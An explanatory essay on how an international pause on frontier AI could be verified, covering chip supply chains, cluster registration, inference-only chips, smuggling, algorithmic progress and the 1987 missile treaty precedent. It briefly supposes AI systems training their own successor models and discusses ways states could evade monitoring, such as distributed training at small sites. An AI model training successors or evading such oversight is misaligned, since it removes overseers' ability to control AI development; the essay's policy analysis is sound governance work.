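New chips are the easiest part of AI to monitor because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Mint reports that each machine ships in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

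Inspectors would probably do best to count memory and packaging. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's supply of memory and packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Most logic chips go into other products, so inspectors who counted them would spend much of their time on chips unrelated to AI.

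This concentration also creates a diplomatic problem. Nearly all the factories are in places friendly to the United States, so China would need its own way of checking what they made. China would also have to agree on inspections in Taiwan, which it claims as its territory.

For chips already in use, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computation in a training run. Under the proposal, according to *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from MIRI, the research institute behind the draft agreement, owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than a few kitchen ovens, while a hundred thousand draw about 70 megawatts before cooling,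 as much as a small city. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that states could find all the relevant facilities because such facilities need so much computing power and electricity. That is convincing for the largest sites, but a building with a few dozen chips could easily escape notice.

Electricity use does not reveal whether a data centre is training a model, so *The Closing Window* recommends developing ways to distinguish training from inference on the chips themselves. Inspectors or tamper-proof cameras would check that nobody has modified the hardware. These methods work only on declared chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that they cannot prevent a secret data centre from improving algorithms and then training with them. Inspectors could also scan requests to registered models for signs of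 forbidden research. But running a model takes fairly few chips, so this would be reliable only if inspectors monitored virtually every cluster.

Inspectors working inside AI companies could check rules that are hard to verify by counting chips, such as a ban on AI doing research by itself. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to frontier laboratories and permission to read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of computer use.

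However, an inspector who reads a rival's code may learn its best ideas. If the inspector's state is behind, those ideas would help it catch up, leaving the rival less time to respond to cheating. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not this security risk, so the true cost could be much higher.

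Countries would also need to decide how to respond to a violation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to check each country's regulation and a treaty that denies advanced chips to countries without the agency's approval. The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions similarly. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* considers harsher measures, including destroying a violator's infrastructure. Neither approach would be easy to use against a nuclear power, so between the United States and China the main penalty would probably be the end of the pause, as in Gan's model.

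### Replacing chips that can train

Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues want to make cheating harder by changing the chips. Training a model means running it forwards to get an answer, then working backwards to calculate how to adjust each of its values. Inference needs only the first step. Their October 2026 proposal would end production of chips that can do both training and inference, and replace them with inference-only chips that restrict the operations needed for training. Holliday told Nautilus that designers could also make these chips run only models that had passed safety standards. Inference-only chips would stop AI systems, as well as people, from training a successor model.

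The strictest version builds a single model permanently into a chip's circuits, and one company already sells something like this. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a chip from Taalas, a Toronto start-up, that contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with eight billion adjustable values. Taalas claims that the chip runs the model 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but nobody had tested this independently. The chip needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. But frontier models are far larger, and at the same density, a model with a trillion values would fill 125 such chips.

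A chip that can run only one model loses much of its value when a better model appears, which limits its appeal today. During a pause, this disadvantage would mostly disappear. Ordinary AI chips are also poorly suited to inference. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) finds that they use only a single-digit percentage of their arithmetic capacity when generating text and have too little memory to hold a modern model. Inference-only chips might therefore be cheaper to use than the chips they replaced, although the savings would depend on how many companies could make them and how soon.

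### Old chips, smuggling, better algorithms and cost

The proposal is weakest at the beginning, when the world would still have many chips that can train AI. Its supporters want governments to register these chips, check that they are not being used for training, and retire them as the new chips arrive. Fithian expects registration to work well because chips are expensive and leave records when companies buy them or deduct them on their taxes. This argument is persuasive for American businesses but less so for a government that wants to hide its purchases.

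Even a very good census might miss enough chips to matter. If there were 20 million chips in the world, missing half a percent would leave 100,000 uncounted, roughly the number used to train GPT-6 Astra. Anyone cheating would still have to hide the use of those chips for months. Fithian adds that OpenAI has more hardware than all of China, so a secret Chinese project on that scale would take up a large part of the country's supply. Anyone cheating could instead try to train one model across many small sites, which would be slower but harder to detect.

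Until the new chips are ready, governments could require companies to spend all their compute on inference, a simple rule that AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests. The AI Futures Project intends this as a stopgap for one country, but two countries could also adopt it.

Smuggling would matter most before the pause began, since a government that expected chip production to stop would have good reason to stockpile. Afterwards, smugglers could sell only existing chips, and the supply would shrink as those wore out. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think officials could introduce these checks in about a year and use them to help monitor an international agreement. Introducing them before any negotiations would limit how many chips were unaccounted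 for when a pause began.

Better algorithms are the main threat to a long pause. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, three members of the group behind the proposal, argue in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a Spanish version of their article in Mint, that a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose a model like Astra takes 100,000 chips to train now and that number halves every year. After ten years it would take about 100, still above MIRI's registration limit of 16. If the number fell by two thirds every year, it would drop below 16 within eight years, and anyone with a small server room could try to train such a model.

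Progress would probably be slower than that during a pause, because researchers find better algorithms partly by training models to test them. But a state could run these tests in secret on relatively few chips, with help from existing AI models. To last ten years, the chip plan therefore has to include some limits on research, which are much harder to check than limits on chips.

A pause would also hurt people waiting for a better model, such as medical researchers. Eichengreen and colleagues answer the complaint that their plan would slow AI down by saying in Mint that this is the point. They suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could openly use training-capable chips for approved work. They admit that companies whose models were already approved could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. A model fixed in silicon would also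 be hard to correct. The Taalas chip allows small adjustments, but fixing a serious flaw in the model might mean replacing the hardware.

China might object most to the timing. A joint pause would freeze the gap between the countries as well as their progress, so China would be accepting second place for up to ten years. The frontrunner in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds it easier to pause because a pause would preserve its lead. The United States might have to offer China something in return, such as access to the best approved models or to the chips that run them.

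### The missile treaty of 1987

The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem of trust in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each country told the other how many missiles it had and where they were, and for thirteen years could send inspectors to the other's declared sites at short notice.

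Inspectors also lived beside one missile factory in each country. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors watched the gates around the clock and could X-ray large containers as they left. So the treaty could work even with a factory that made both legal and illegal products, if inspectors could tell them apart. The treaty is a much better precedent for AI than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

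The comparison is less helpful for today's AI chips. A banned missile was illegal wherever inspectors found it, but the same chip can be used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. Inference-only chips would make the two cases more alike. Once the old chips were gone, inspectors would only have to look for forbidden kinds of chip, and would not need to know what each permitted chip was computing.

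To verify a pause, inspectors would have to account for millions of small chips, whereas arms control inspectors counted a few thousand large missiles. Missiles, unlike chips, also had no commercial customers, so destroying them cost companies little business. A trained model is a file, so a country that secretly finished one could still copy and hide it after inspectors had found the chips.

The biggest difference is how quickly a violation becomes dangerous. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia, which had taken over the Soviet Union's obligations, of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials later said that the flight tests had begun in the late 2000s. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. It could safely take ten years to respond because a few extra missiles hardly changed the balance between two countries with thousands of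 nuclear warheads. In Gan's example, a country has at most a year to do so.

Gan mentions a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, a later treaty on long-range weapons. It treated gathering information, judging how much a violation mattered, and responding in time as separate tasks. Negotiators of an AI pause would have to agree in advance on how to judge violations and respond to them, since a long argument about whether a suspicious data centre broke the rules could use up all the time available for a response.

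### The talks that have begun

The American and Chinese governments now have a forum where they could discuss such rules. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments were due to talk again by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

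Neither government has announced a pause as a subject for these talks. The day after the American announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). An incident channel is still useful because it lets one government ask about a suspicious event before assuming the worst. But it doesn't give either side a count of the other's chips or a right to inspect them.

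Plan A's date allows for this reluctance, since Trump's term ends in January 2029. A successor who wanted an agreement that year would need reliable tools to check it. Governments can work on some of these tools before deciding whether to pause. *The Closing Window* recommends that they fund research on chip monitoring now and sell chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections later.
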